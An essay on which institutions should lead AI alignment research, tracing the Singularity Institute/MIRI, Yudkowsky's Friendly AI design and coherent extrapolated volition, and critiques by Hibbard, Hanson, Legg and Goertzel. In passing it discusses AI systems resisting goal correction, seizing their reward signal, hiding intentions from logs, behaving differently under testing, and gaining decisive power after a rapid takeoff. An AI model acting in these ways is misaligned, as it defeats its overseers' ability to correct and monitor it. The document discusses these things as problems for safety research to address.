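# Who should lead friendly AI and alignment research: nonprofits, universities, companies and governments

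## What the question means and who the candidates are

AI alignment research is the work of getting advanced artificial intelligence to pursue what people intend, or what is good for them. An older name for much of this work is friendly AI, which dates from around 2000, when a small American charity called the Singularity Institute set out to build a benevolent machine intelligence itself. University centres, companies and the British government have since taken up the work. Each has some claim to lead it, and people in the field still disagree about which kind of institution should. They disagree partly about facts, such as who has the money and who has access to the models, and partly because they mean different things by "alignment" and "lead".

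### From friendly AI to alignment

"Friendly AI" is Singularity Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a very capable AI designed so that its goals are, and stay, good for humanity. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction published in May, contrasts such a system with the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the book-length treatment published the next month, defines the subject by conduct. An AI that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals should act in ways that benefit people and do not harm them. Yudkowsky did not mean that engineers should copy the human instinct for friendship into a machine. In one of his examples, a traffic controller works on a planet whose inhabitants fight over which side of the road to drive on. A Friendly controller sends cars to whichever side causes fewer accidents, without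 needing to be told beforehand which side that is.

He set hard conditions. Yudkowsky expected AI to improve far past the human level, perhaps very quickly, into what writers now call superintelligence: an AI much more capable than any human in almost every field. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is of limited intelligence or believes something false, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a machine by force. That leaves the design of its goals to carry nearly all the weight. (His 2004 proposal for those goals, coherent extrapolated volition, was that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster.)

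The newer name, "alignment", came into use in the autumn of 2014. In *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay dated 14 November, Stuart Russell (2014), a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, discussed the danger of a machine that pursues a badly chosen objective. Because of his standing, the argument reached readers who had never heard of the Singularity Institute. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford reproduced the central passage, in which Russell asked his colleagues to build intelligence "provably aligned with human values" and spoke of "the value alignment problem". Meanwhile the Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, was drafting a research agenda. According to a contributor writing from MIRI's side in an online discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, the drafts still used "Friendly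 AI" on 23 October but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI released the agenda on 23 December with a post, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), applied the word "aligned" to a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

It is unclear who coined the term. The MIRI contributor remembers Russell suggesting it before anyone used it in public, but another participant in the same discussion says they asked Russell at an event and he denied coining it. The dates do not settle the matter, because Russell's essay dates from the same four weeks in which MIRI changed its drafts. The contributor adds that MIRI left out the word "value" so that readers would not think teaching human values to a machine was the whole problem. The shorter phrase spread over the next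 few years. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, another online discussion, dates its real success to 2018, when a newsletter and then a research forum took it as their name.

"Alignment" is also a looser term than "friendly AI". *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives the usual description of the problem as ensuring that AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, which leaves open which of the two to aim for. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2020 paper by Gabriel that separates five possible targets: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A chatbot that drafts a misleading advertisement on request follows its instructions and probably its user's intentions, but acts against the interests of everyone who reads the advertisement.

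How we define alignment directly affects who should lead. If alignment means that a system does what its developer intends, the developer is well placed to lead, since it knows what it intended and can see when the system fails. But if it means that the system is good for people in general, neither a company nor a charity has special standing to say what is good for them.

### Four things that "lead" can mean

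An institution might lead by building the advanced system, by choosing the research agenda, by doing most of the research, or by judging whether a system is safe. People arguing about who should lead often switch between these meanings.

*Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, gives the original stated mission of the Singularity Institute, a charity, from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Today companies do nearly all the work of building AI. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a count in which industry produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024. Frontier models are the most capable models in existence at a given time, and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier companies.

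Choosing the agenda takes far fewer resources. MIRI had no advanced system in 2014, but its agenda set out six topics, including decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that people could work on immediately and that ordinary AI research would otherwise neglect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, covers a much broader range of topics, from system evaluations to the risk of losing control of an AI. Anyone can write such a list, but its influence depends on whether the people with money and models adopt it.

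Companies lead universities in citations, a common measure of research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted citations to papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from 2020 to March 2025. Google DeepMind's papers had 69,453, more than those of the top four academic institutions combined. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ranked far above the leading universities. But citations measure attention, and work on a famous company's model attracts attention whatever its quality. The paper also credits universities with many of the basic concepts that companies later refine.

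Judging safety is the role with the least settled arrangements. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found no established mechanism for checking, before a model's release, the developer's own decision that its risks are acceptable. Outside organisations that test a company's models can notice things the company misses, but they often have limited access. Judging safety is also getting harder for everyone, because models now distinguish tests from real use more often and may behave differently in each.

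That report is a fair example of how different roles can suit different institutions. Governments at a 2023 summit commissioned it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran the secretariat. A writing team drawn largely from universities and nonprofits had full discretion over the content. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed a draft, as did dozens of civil society groups, and the writers decided which comments to accept. Companies are useful reviewers because they know things about their own systems that nobody else does, but as authors they would have been assessing their own work. A government can fund such a report and convene the contributors, but experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations might have been slow to trust a text written by one ministry. The arrangement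 is limited in that it produces a survey of the evidence without policy recommendations and gives nobody the power to hold back a model's release.

### The four kinds of institution

What staff are rewarded for depends heavily on who employs them. *Bridging Boundaries* (Menking, Elswah and colleagues, 2025) compares universities, companies, governments and nonprofits in trust and safety, the field that studies how people use the internet to harm others. Some details will differ in AI safety, a neighbouring field, but the incentives the paper describes come from the type of employer and should largely carry over.

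Donors fund charities. The Singularity Institute was a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code, so gifts to it were tax-deductible. A charity has no shareholders; its board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive and commonly chooses its own new members. Donors cannot dismiss anyone, but they can stop giving. Charities can depend heavily on their donors, as several projects learned in November 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency firm FTX ended the FTX Future Fund, a new source of money for AI safety. Menking and colleagues found that researchers at nonprofits succeed by influencing policy, attracting press coverage and winning the next grant.

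University centres often depend on donations too. The Future of Life Institute reported that Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley began with a grant of over $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. These centres differ from nonprofits because the university employs the researchers. It can replace a director or close a centre, but a professor with tenure keeps a job either way and can publish unwelcome results at little personal risk. Promotion depends on papers, citations and grants, and Menking and colleagues point out that the rewards go to contributions that other academics value. A nonprofit policy manager interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) funds student fellowships at universities because of their ethical oversight and neutrality. Another interviewee suspected that the AI safety community has some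 prejudice against universities because it believes much of the good work has come from elsewhere.

Companies get their money from investors and customers, and shareholders normally elect the board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Some AI companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests, but the public has no vote on who the directors are. A formal power of dismissal does not always work in practice, as the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI in late 2023 showed. Companies use performance targets, promotions and stock to reward researchers for work that serves the business, though Menking and colleagues mention exceptions such as Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, where staff may also pursue scholarly questions.

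Taxpayers fund a government institute, and its leaders answer to ministers through a department. Ministers can change its budget or remit, and a new government may want something different from it. Menking and colleagues describe a working culture that values neutral evidence that can withstand public scrutiny and inform an actual decision, and that generally avoids speculative claims. That caution suits the testing of existing models, but it suits alignment research less well because the field's gravest worry is a machine that nobody has built yet.

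### Five tests

Nonprofits, universities, companies and governments can be compared on five criteria: money, skilled staff, access to compute and models, independence from commercial pressure, and accountability to the public.

Companies have far more money for AI research than universities do. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* compares the US federal government's $1.5 billion for non-defence academic AI research with Google's spending on DeepMind alone, which was the same amount. Funding also needs to be steady, since a ten-year research programme cannot easily run on one-year grants. Staff tend to move to better-funded organisations. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes the ever-growing pay that frontier companies use to attract leading researchers, although people also move back from companies to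 universities.

Compute is the computing power used to train, run or study models. Model access is what a researcher may do with a model, from sending it questions, as any customer can, to inspecting its internals and its training. Projects differ widely in how much of either they need. Work on MIRI's 2014 topics required little beyond mathematicians, but anyone who wants to know why a frontier model deceives its testers needs access to that model.

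Commercial pressure can distort both what a company studies and what it reports. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes Dai's 2025 charge that under financial incentives alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise". The policy manager who funds fellowships complained that companies have business reasons to make their models look extremely robust, and that people believe them because they employ the best scientists. Competition is a separate problem, because a company that takes its time over safety may lose ground to one that does not. OpenAI acknowledged this danger in its charter. These pressures are a reason to want someone outside the company to check its research, though they don't prove that any given piece of it is wrong.

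An institution is accountable if someone outside it can demand an explanation and penalize it for a bad one. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, but most such efforts remain voluntary. Independence doesn't make an institution accountable. A charity with one generous donor and a board that picks its own successors may be free of commercial pressure and still answer to almost nobody.

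### Chronology, 2000 to 2026

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, and FHI opened at Oxford in 2005. DeepMind started in London in 2010. The Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2013. In 2014 *Superintelligence*, by FHI's director Nick Bostrom, brought the subject a much larger audience. OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area and CHAI opened at Berkeley. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Paul Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI, set up the Alignment Research Center that year, and the outside evaluator METR later grew out of it. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off a commercial race. In 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and created the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Oxford closed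 FHI in 2024. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By February 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, was also working at LawZero, a new nonprofit. The second Singapore list of research priorities followed in July 2026.

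## The Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2012: a charity that planned to build friendly AI itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, using the Atkinses' money. The name refers to the moment when machines smarter than people take over technical progress, after which nobody can say much about the future. Yudkowsky wanted that moment to come soon, and the institute's first purpose was to speed up the development of AI.

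That purpose changed over the next few years. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. In *Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, he already treated a badly designed AI as a threat to human survival. Yet he still wanted a Friendly one soon after computers became powerful enough, partly because he thought it would help people handle other dangerous technologies, such as nanotechnology. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled a sharper break that came later, when he knew he had to stop and say "I'm not ready." The institute's stated mission in 2000 was to create the AI, but by 2010 it was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and to foster a community of researchers who would work on it.

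### Money, staff and the Summits

The institute ran on little money. It began taking donations in April 2001, after it received tax-exempt status, and that July started work on Flare, a programming language for writing AI. It cancelled Flare in 2003. That April, Yudkowsky told supporters on a mailing list that he needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talent. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004. In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where the technology companies and their investors were.

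One of those investors was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. In the winter of 2005–06 he led a fundraising drive that matched gifts up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined the board of advisors. A drive that ended in January 2011 was of similar size, with Jaan Tallinn, one of the creators of Skype, and Edwin Evans matching gifts up to $125,000. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than the most the 2005–06 drive would match. The institute recovered part of the money through legal action and made her its chief compliance officer. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

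The institute was much better at drawing an audience. On 13 May 2006, the first Singularity Summit brought academics, entrepreneurs and futurists to Stanford for a day to discuss machines that might overtake human intelligence. The institute held a Summit every year until 2012, in the Bay Area or New York, and the 2010 Summit helped DeepMind's founders reach Thiel. Yudkowsky also recruited through his writing. In February 2009 he set up LessWrong, a community blog about rationality, and *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits it with bringing in many of the institute's visiting fellows. At least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 first came across it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. In December 2012, seven months after a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell published a critical review of the institute, it sold the Summit to Singularity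 University.

The institute did support one serious attempt at AI software. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran a company called Novamente, became its director of research in September 2007. In July 2008 the institute and Novamente backed the launch of OpenCog, an open-source AI project that Goertzel directed. A Google programme for student programmers paid for 11 interns that summer. But OpenCog followed Goertzel's ideas about how to build an AI, and Yudkowsky's own design was never built.

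### The design in "Creating Friendly AI"

The design starts from what Yudkowsky called a seed AI, a program that can understand and rewrite its own code. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Programmers can't rely on writing a rule into the code and forbidding the program to change it, because a program that rebuilds all of itself will keep the rule only if it has a reason to. The AI therefore has to want its goals to be right, and to treat its programmers' corrections as a way of getting them right.

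Yudkowsky gave the planned AI a single ultimate goal, Friendliness, from which all its other goals had to follow. If the programmers wanted the AI to spend its early years improving itself, they could make self-improvement a separate goal with a high weight, but the AI would then pursue it even when it did people no good. Yudkowsky told them to work out why they wanted self-improvement, which was that a more capable Friendly AI could help more people, and to give the AI that reason. If the AI later learned that some improvement would not help people, it would have no motive to make it.

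A young AI knows too little to work out such links for itself, so its programmers have to tell it. Yudkowsky's AI treats what they type as evidence, in the way that a doctor treats a test result. His worked example is the claim that curiosity leads to discoveries. The AI begins by giving this a 10 percent chance. Imagine 100,000 possible worlds. The claim is true in 10,000 of them, and in 9,000 of those the programmer says so. It is false in the other 90,000, and in only 9 of those does the programmer mistakenly say that it is true. Once the AI reads the statement, it knows that it is in one of 9,009 worlds, and the probability of the claim becomes

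9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 9) ≈ 99.9 percent.

The jump is that large almost entirely because the programmer so rarely endorses a false claim. If the programmer endorsed one false claim in ten, the same sentence would raise the AI's confidence only to 50 percent. Programmers therefore have to be honest about their doubts. If one in five of the statements they label 99 percent certain turns out wrong, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80 percent. Yudkowsky admitted that the programmers also supply the AI's initial trust in them, but he pointed out that the AI can test their reliability as it gains experience.

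Yudkowsky applied the same treatment to the AI's ultimate goals by making them uncertain. An AI that is certain of three goals would refuse to let a programmer delete the third, because it predicts that its future self would then pursue only two of them. If the AI instead holds hypotheses about what Friendliness is, and regards its programmers as people who know something about the answer, it treats their corrections as information about its goal. He warned that attaching probabilities to goals isn't enough. An AI that defines its goal as whatever a certain signal indicates has a motive to seize control of the signal. In one of his scenarios, an AI meant to satisfy its programmer proposes to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

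If all this worked, the programmers' own moral opinions would hardly matter. Yudkowsky hoped that any competent team that succeeded would end up with the same Friendly AI, because the AI would correct its makers' moral errors as well as their factual ones. He was less sure that every competent team could afford all the safeguards. One was a "flight recorder", a record complete enough for engineers to reconstruct the AI's state at any moment. Checking the full record would take as much computing as the AI had used since its creation. He expected only very large, richly funded projects to have a flight recorder, and did not expect the institute to be among them at the start. A poorer project could keep frequent backups and have the AI help build a readable log of its thoughts. The log would reveal an AI's intention to hide something only if that intention appeared in the log before the AI acted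 on it.

### Why a small team should build the first one

The case for a small, careful team rests partly on how quickly an AI might improve. Yudkowsky thought that a designer of Friendly AI should plan for a "hard takeoff", in which a machine goes from modest ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, just as an engineer designs a bridge for far heavier traffic than anyone expects. He also believed that a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome.

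If Yudkowsky was right about speed, the first such system would decide the outcome. It would develop new technology faster than anyone could respond, and could have nearly absolute physical power. He did not expect a population of superintelligences to keep one another in check, because if people kept creating them, an aggressive one would eventually appear. He preferred that a good one arrive first and prevent this. Even its first version would have to avoid any error from which people could not recover.

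Yudkowsky believed that most builders do not see the danger. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), a message to two mailing lists, he wrote that he knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher understood enough to have written them unaided. He expected the problem to get worse as computers grew more powerful, because people would need less insight to build an AI but just as much to make it Friendly. Eventually somebody could build one by brute force without understanding what they had made.

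These premises are reasons for wanting a careful group to finish first, but they don't show that a small charity could do it. For that Yudkowsky needed two further claims, both of which he made in 2001. The first was that Friendliness would add little work. He expected even a hasty project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on it as on the rest of the AI. The second was that talent matters more than money, so the brightest researchers would have the most advanced projects. If differences in funding outweighed differences in intelligence, he wrote, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI researchers accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. In that case, a charity would do better to spread the theory than to enter the race.

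He meant the institute to do both. He called his strategy of picking a technology and helping it along "selective support". It suited a tiny organisation because even the first dollar does some good, whereas a campaign for a law achieves little until it has enough political power to win. He also expected legislators to insist on unbreakable commands like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which he thought would fail. And an inspector could check that a program had certain features, but not whether its programmers had been honest with themselves. He allowed that a review board might help if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board, but he thought the board might also do harm by imposing its ideas on all the others.

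### Hibbard: the owners will decide

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, criticised the plan for avoiding politics. He argued that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, whose owners would set the machines' values to serve profit if they were corporations, or political and military power if they were governments. The breakthroughs might well come from idealistic individuals, but wealthy organisations would read their papers, hire them or buy their work, and a state could seize it. He believed that only a strong public movement could get governments to regulate AI for everyone's benefit. He also complained that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a company could define them to suit itself.

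Yudkowsky answered the next day. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger is someone doing it by accident. Anyone skilled enough to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it values that represent the whole species. He doubted that such a person would use the skill for something "so small and mean" as profit or power. A person without the skill would build a machine that did something unintended. So, in his view, voters and companies had nothing to fight over. On selling out, he said that the institute was a nonprofit and "I am not for sale at any price." He conceded that his theory was incomplete.

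That reply addresses the worry about greedy founders well, but the worry about owners less well. Yudkowsky's integrity could not stop a company from using published ideas or a government from taking unpublished ones. Hibbard (2003) insisted in response that the essential algorithms would not stay secret from powerful organisations. He compared AI with nuclear power, which is also hard to make safe, but which people still expect officials to inspect.

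Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. Hibbard (2003) offered a draft on 29 May, noting that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement. It would cover any machine that learns and exceeds some speed, perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only value. Experts in human behaviour would train it to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. In the strict version, only a government project could build these machines. Hibbard modelled the project on the wartime atomic bomb programme, and it could likewise pursue competing designs. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters that lacked an inspection certificate, and an international body would coordinate inspections. In the looser version, licensed private projects could take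 part, with government inspectors on their design teams and the burden of proof on the designers.

The draft was more specific than Yudkowsky had expected from anyone, and much of it concerns things officials can check, such as chips and buildings. Its weak point is the value it prescribes. Yudkowsky later mocked such proposals by imagining an AI that covers the universe with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard thought no truly intelligent machine would confuse a drawing with a happy person. But if Yudkowsky was right, the law would have forced every project in the country to make the same fatal mistake. In 2001 he had feared that regulation would do this.

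Hibbard (2005) returned to the subject in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, after Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI follow humanity's extrapolated wishes. As he read it, the institute's implicit plan was to build true AI before anyone else, which he found hard to imagine given the competition from Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. Even if the institute came first, Hibbard expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued. He cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who received that kind of threat after applying in 1977 to patent an encryption device. Hibbard also thought the institute could not safely leave politics until later. If it eventually asked voters to stop other people's AI projects, they would probably refuse because they would already be enjoying the benefits.

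The prediction about rivals has held up well, since companies now build nearly all advanced AI. The Davida case is weaker support for the takeover, because it shows officials silencing a researcher, and Hibbard noted that the government later more or less gave up trying to suppress work on cryptography. On Yudkowsky's premises, a takeoff would last hours and give officials no time to intervene. But they could have intervened during the years of work the project would have needed before then, since the institute published its ideas and held a conference every year.

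Hibbard also objected on moral grounds. The institute's defenders seemed to him contemptuous of the general public, and he compared them to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. Yudkowsky's defence was that the finished AI would represent the whole human species and could improve morally, as civilisations do. But this promise about the AI gives the public no way to stop or correct the people building it.

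### Whether one careful team could get ahead

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, doubted the plan for a more practical reason. Commenting on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, he described the institute as one small group among many, trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. He thought such a group was unlikely to finish first, and that if it didn't, its work was unlikely to affect the future. He added that people who try to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design will probably miss important things.

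Yudkowsky replied that Friendly AI research is AI research that rules out large regions of the design space as unstable, rather than work on a separate part to be added to an AI. He said researchers must ignore rivals and time pressure to see what the problem requires. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that nobody gains by reaching a bad outcome sooner. This is a sound argument for caution, but it doesn't make a cautious team faster. In 2001 Yudkowsky had thought that care would add little to the work, which was one of the claims that made it plausible for a small team to win. By 2008 he had abandoned that claim and was describing a problem with no assurance that researchers had the skill to solve it.

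The quarrel over speed went back to at least May 2003, when Goertzel told both sides that their key disagreement was about takeoff, in a message that Hibbard (2003) quoted in his reply. Some people thought that a radical insight could produce a sudden takeoff, and others expected true AI to arrive gradually. The economist Robin Hanson argued for the gradual view in a long debate with Yudkowsky on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in November and December 2008.

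Hanson asked readers to imagine a company seeking investors for a plan to build tools, keep them to itself and use them to build better tools until it outgrew the rest of the economy. Few investors would believe it. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart tried something similar in the 1960s, with a team that used its own inventions to make itself more productive. The team produced important ideas, including the computer mouse, but did not come close to overtaking everyone else. Hanson also noted that farming and industry each made the human economy grow much faster, but no small group kept the gains, because knowledge leaked and people traded. He expected AI to need a great many modest innovations from many sources, so a team that refused to buy from outsiders would fall behind one that bought from them.

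Yudkowsky thought the comparison with Engelbart left out the important difference. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not give them better brains, while an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking improves the thing that produces the improvements. He also pointed to human evolution, in which modest changes to an ape's brain led to a species that no other animal could compete with. The historical record of competing organisations favoured Hanson. Yudkowsky had a reason to think that record might not apply, but no working example of an AI that improved itself in this way. Several companies now have frontier models of roughly equal ability, which fits Hanson's expectation, though people still direct the work of improving those models.

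Goertzel made his fullest objection in an October 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and spent three years as the institute's director of research. The scary idea was that anyone who builds advanced AI without first proving the design safe will very probably end the human race. Goertzel accepted that AI could be dangerous, but he denied that the institute had ever given a rigorous argument that this outcome was very probable, and he doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe from theory alone. He wanted researchers to build early, limited systems in the open, as OpenCog did, and to learn from their behaviour how to make later ones safe.

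Yudkowsky's 2001 book already implies an answer, which is that experience with weak systems may reveal little about a strong one, and that the first strong one may leave nobody able to learn from it. Openness also has a drawback on this view, because published methods help careless developers too. Goertzel's approach needs a long period in which AIs are capable enough for researchers to learn from but still too weak to do permanent harm, which a gradual takeoff would provide but a takeoff lasting hours would not.

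## Coherent extrapolated volition: the goal the Singularity Institute proposed

*Creating Friendly AI* described how an AI could keep learning about its ultimate goal, but left the goal itself largely open. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and "had grown up farther together", wherever those wishes agree.

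He thought choosing the goal would be easier than building any goal into a self-improving machine without killing everyone, a problem the essay left aside. He thought people preferred to argue about what humanity would turn out to want because that was more fun. On one mailing list, he made them donate to the institute before arguing about it. A $10 donation bought 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought the right to argue until the Singularity.

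### From Fred's diamond to humanity's wishes

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his "decision", but says his "volition" is for box B, because it holds the diamond he wants. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would choose if he were different in certain ways, in this case if he knew which box held the diamond.

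The task becomes much harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is what code a Friendly AI should have. He would need years of education, and would have to answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. His present self might not recognise the person he became. But some of his present wishes already apply. For example, even without knowing what a paperclip is, he would not want a machine to fill the solar system with them.

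The definition changes Fred in four ways. "Knew more" covers the example of the boxes. "Thought faster" covers someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would find and prefer a simpler method after another week's thought. Yudkowsky stretches this clause to include thinking better as well as longer.

The clause "were more the people we wished we were" in the definition deals with conflicts inside one person. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts other people. The AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred in him, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky lets Fred decide which of his feelings belong to the person he wants to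 be. Under another clause, the AI counts only the desires that Fred would want it to count.

"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" includes the phrase "had grown up farther together" because people change one another. People often become kinder through arguments and friendships, so the AI has to model these as well as each individual.

Yudkowsky warned people not to treat their friends this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should let the matter rest, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. Yudkowsky also would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. But he thought an AI needs different precautions, and that it would be close to murder for one to grant Fred a fatal wish after he had dismissed its warnings.

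### How the AI weighs disagreement

Yudkowsky offered three rough measures of how far the AI should trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is only a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, such as not wanting the banana if you got it but complaining if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. You would readily agree with it at a short distance, need a long education first at a medium distance, and find it incomprehensible at a long distance.

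All three count more heavily against doing something than against preventing it, so the AI needs less agreement to rule out one narrow possibility than to steer everyone into one. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky thought this would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist, but not filling people's lives with cheesecake.

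Strength of feeling matters as well as numbers. A minor, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. Yudkowsky gave no formula, so the following figures are only an illustration. Multiply each group's share of the population by the strength of its wish and by its clarity, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

60 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6 in favour

10 × 0.9 × 1.0 = 9 against

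The minority prevails. If more thought completely cleared up the majority's muddle, the majority's total would rise to 12 and outweigh the minority's. But a more cautious AI might require twice as much support as opposition, which here means 18, and so still do nothing. When spread and muddle are too great for any answer, Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

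### A starting procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky did not expect the programmers to get such rules right the first time. CEV was to be an "initial dynamic", a first procedure that could rewrite or replace itself, used to find out what code humanity would want to run. The answer might be a better version of CEV, a constitution, or no AI at all. In a mailing-list message on 12 June 2004, he wrote that the question was what extrapolated humankind would decide, which is broader than what it would want. An AI that only tried to satisfy human wishes might alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He wanted the AI to treat its own decisions as an approximation of humanity's.

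Two days after writing the essay, he added a note calling it obsolete. He had confused the starting procedure with what he called a "Nice Place to Live", the kind of world that people might use the procedure to choose. He now thought the rules for weighing agreement belonged mainly to the Nice Place to Live, because a starting procedure that required broad compromise would be too hard to replace. The note corrected this part of the proposal and kept the rest, although he added that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

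The same reasoning led Yudkowsky to reject some obvious protections. He argued against an AI that gave each individual what that individual would want, because humanity could later move from a collective procedure to an individual one but could not move back, so any mistake in the rules between individuals would last forever. He also refused to include a bill of rights, because he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He admitted that without such protections, a selfish 80 percent of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20 percent.

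As a final check before launch, the programmers could appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. But a good future may look appalling. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been disgusted by interracial marriage and answered no. Yudkowsky was not sure that the project would need a Last Judge. He allowed the programmers to switch the AI off before the final launch, but not to adjust its answer. After a failure they could try another definition, up to three in all. Choosing among three options gives them log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future of the species, slightly more than one yes-or-no choice.

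### What CEV implies about who builds the AI

Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers of an AI that follows humanity's wishes "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else."

He tested this with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to make an AI do what they mean, and cautious enough to worry that they might ruin the future of Islam by mistake. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless. They need advice that he would accept from an enemy, such as to distrust his present self, extrapolate, and include everyone in the world. The American would give them the same advice. Both sides can accept this procedure, even if each privately expects the result to favour its own view.

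Yudkowsky first set aside projects run by people who want to rule the world and projects whose staff do not fear their own mistakes. He wrote that he didn't know whether the remaining projects had anything to fight over, and suggested that until they knew, they could agree not to care. That leaves open whether it matters, among these projects, if a charity, a company or a ministry finishes first. He also conceded that the programmers have to choose the first definition of volition, and that different reasonable definitions might lead to different futures.

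He had set aside nearly all the projects that existed. When people asked him about terrorists building an AI, he replied that he would worry first about well-intentioned young university researchers with millions in venture capital. He thought either group would kill everyone, and that academic and corporate researchers were far more likely to do it first, though he gave no figures. Companies did pull ahead, as he expected, but nobody has yet built the kind of machine that would test his claim that it would kill everyone.

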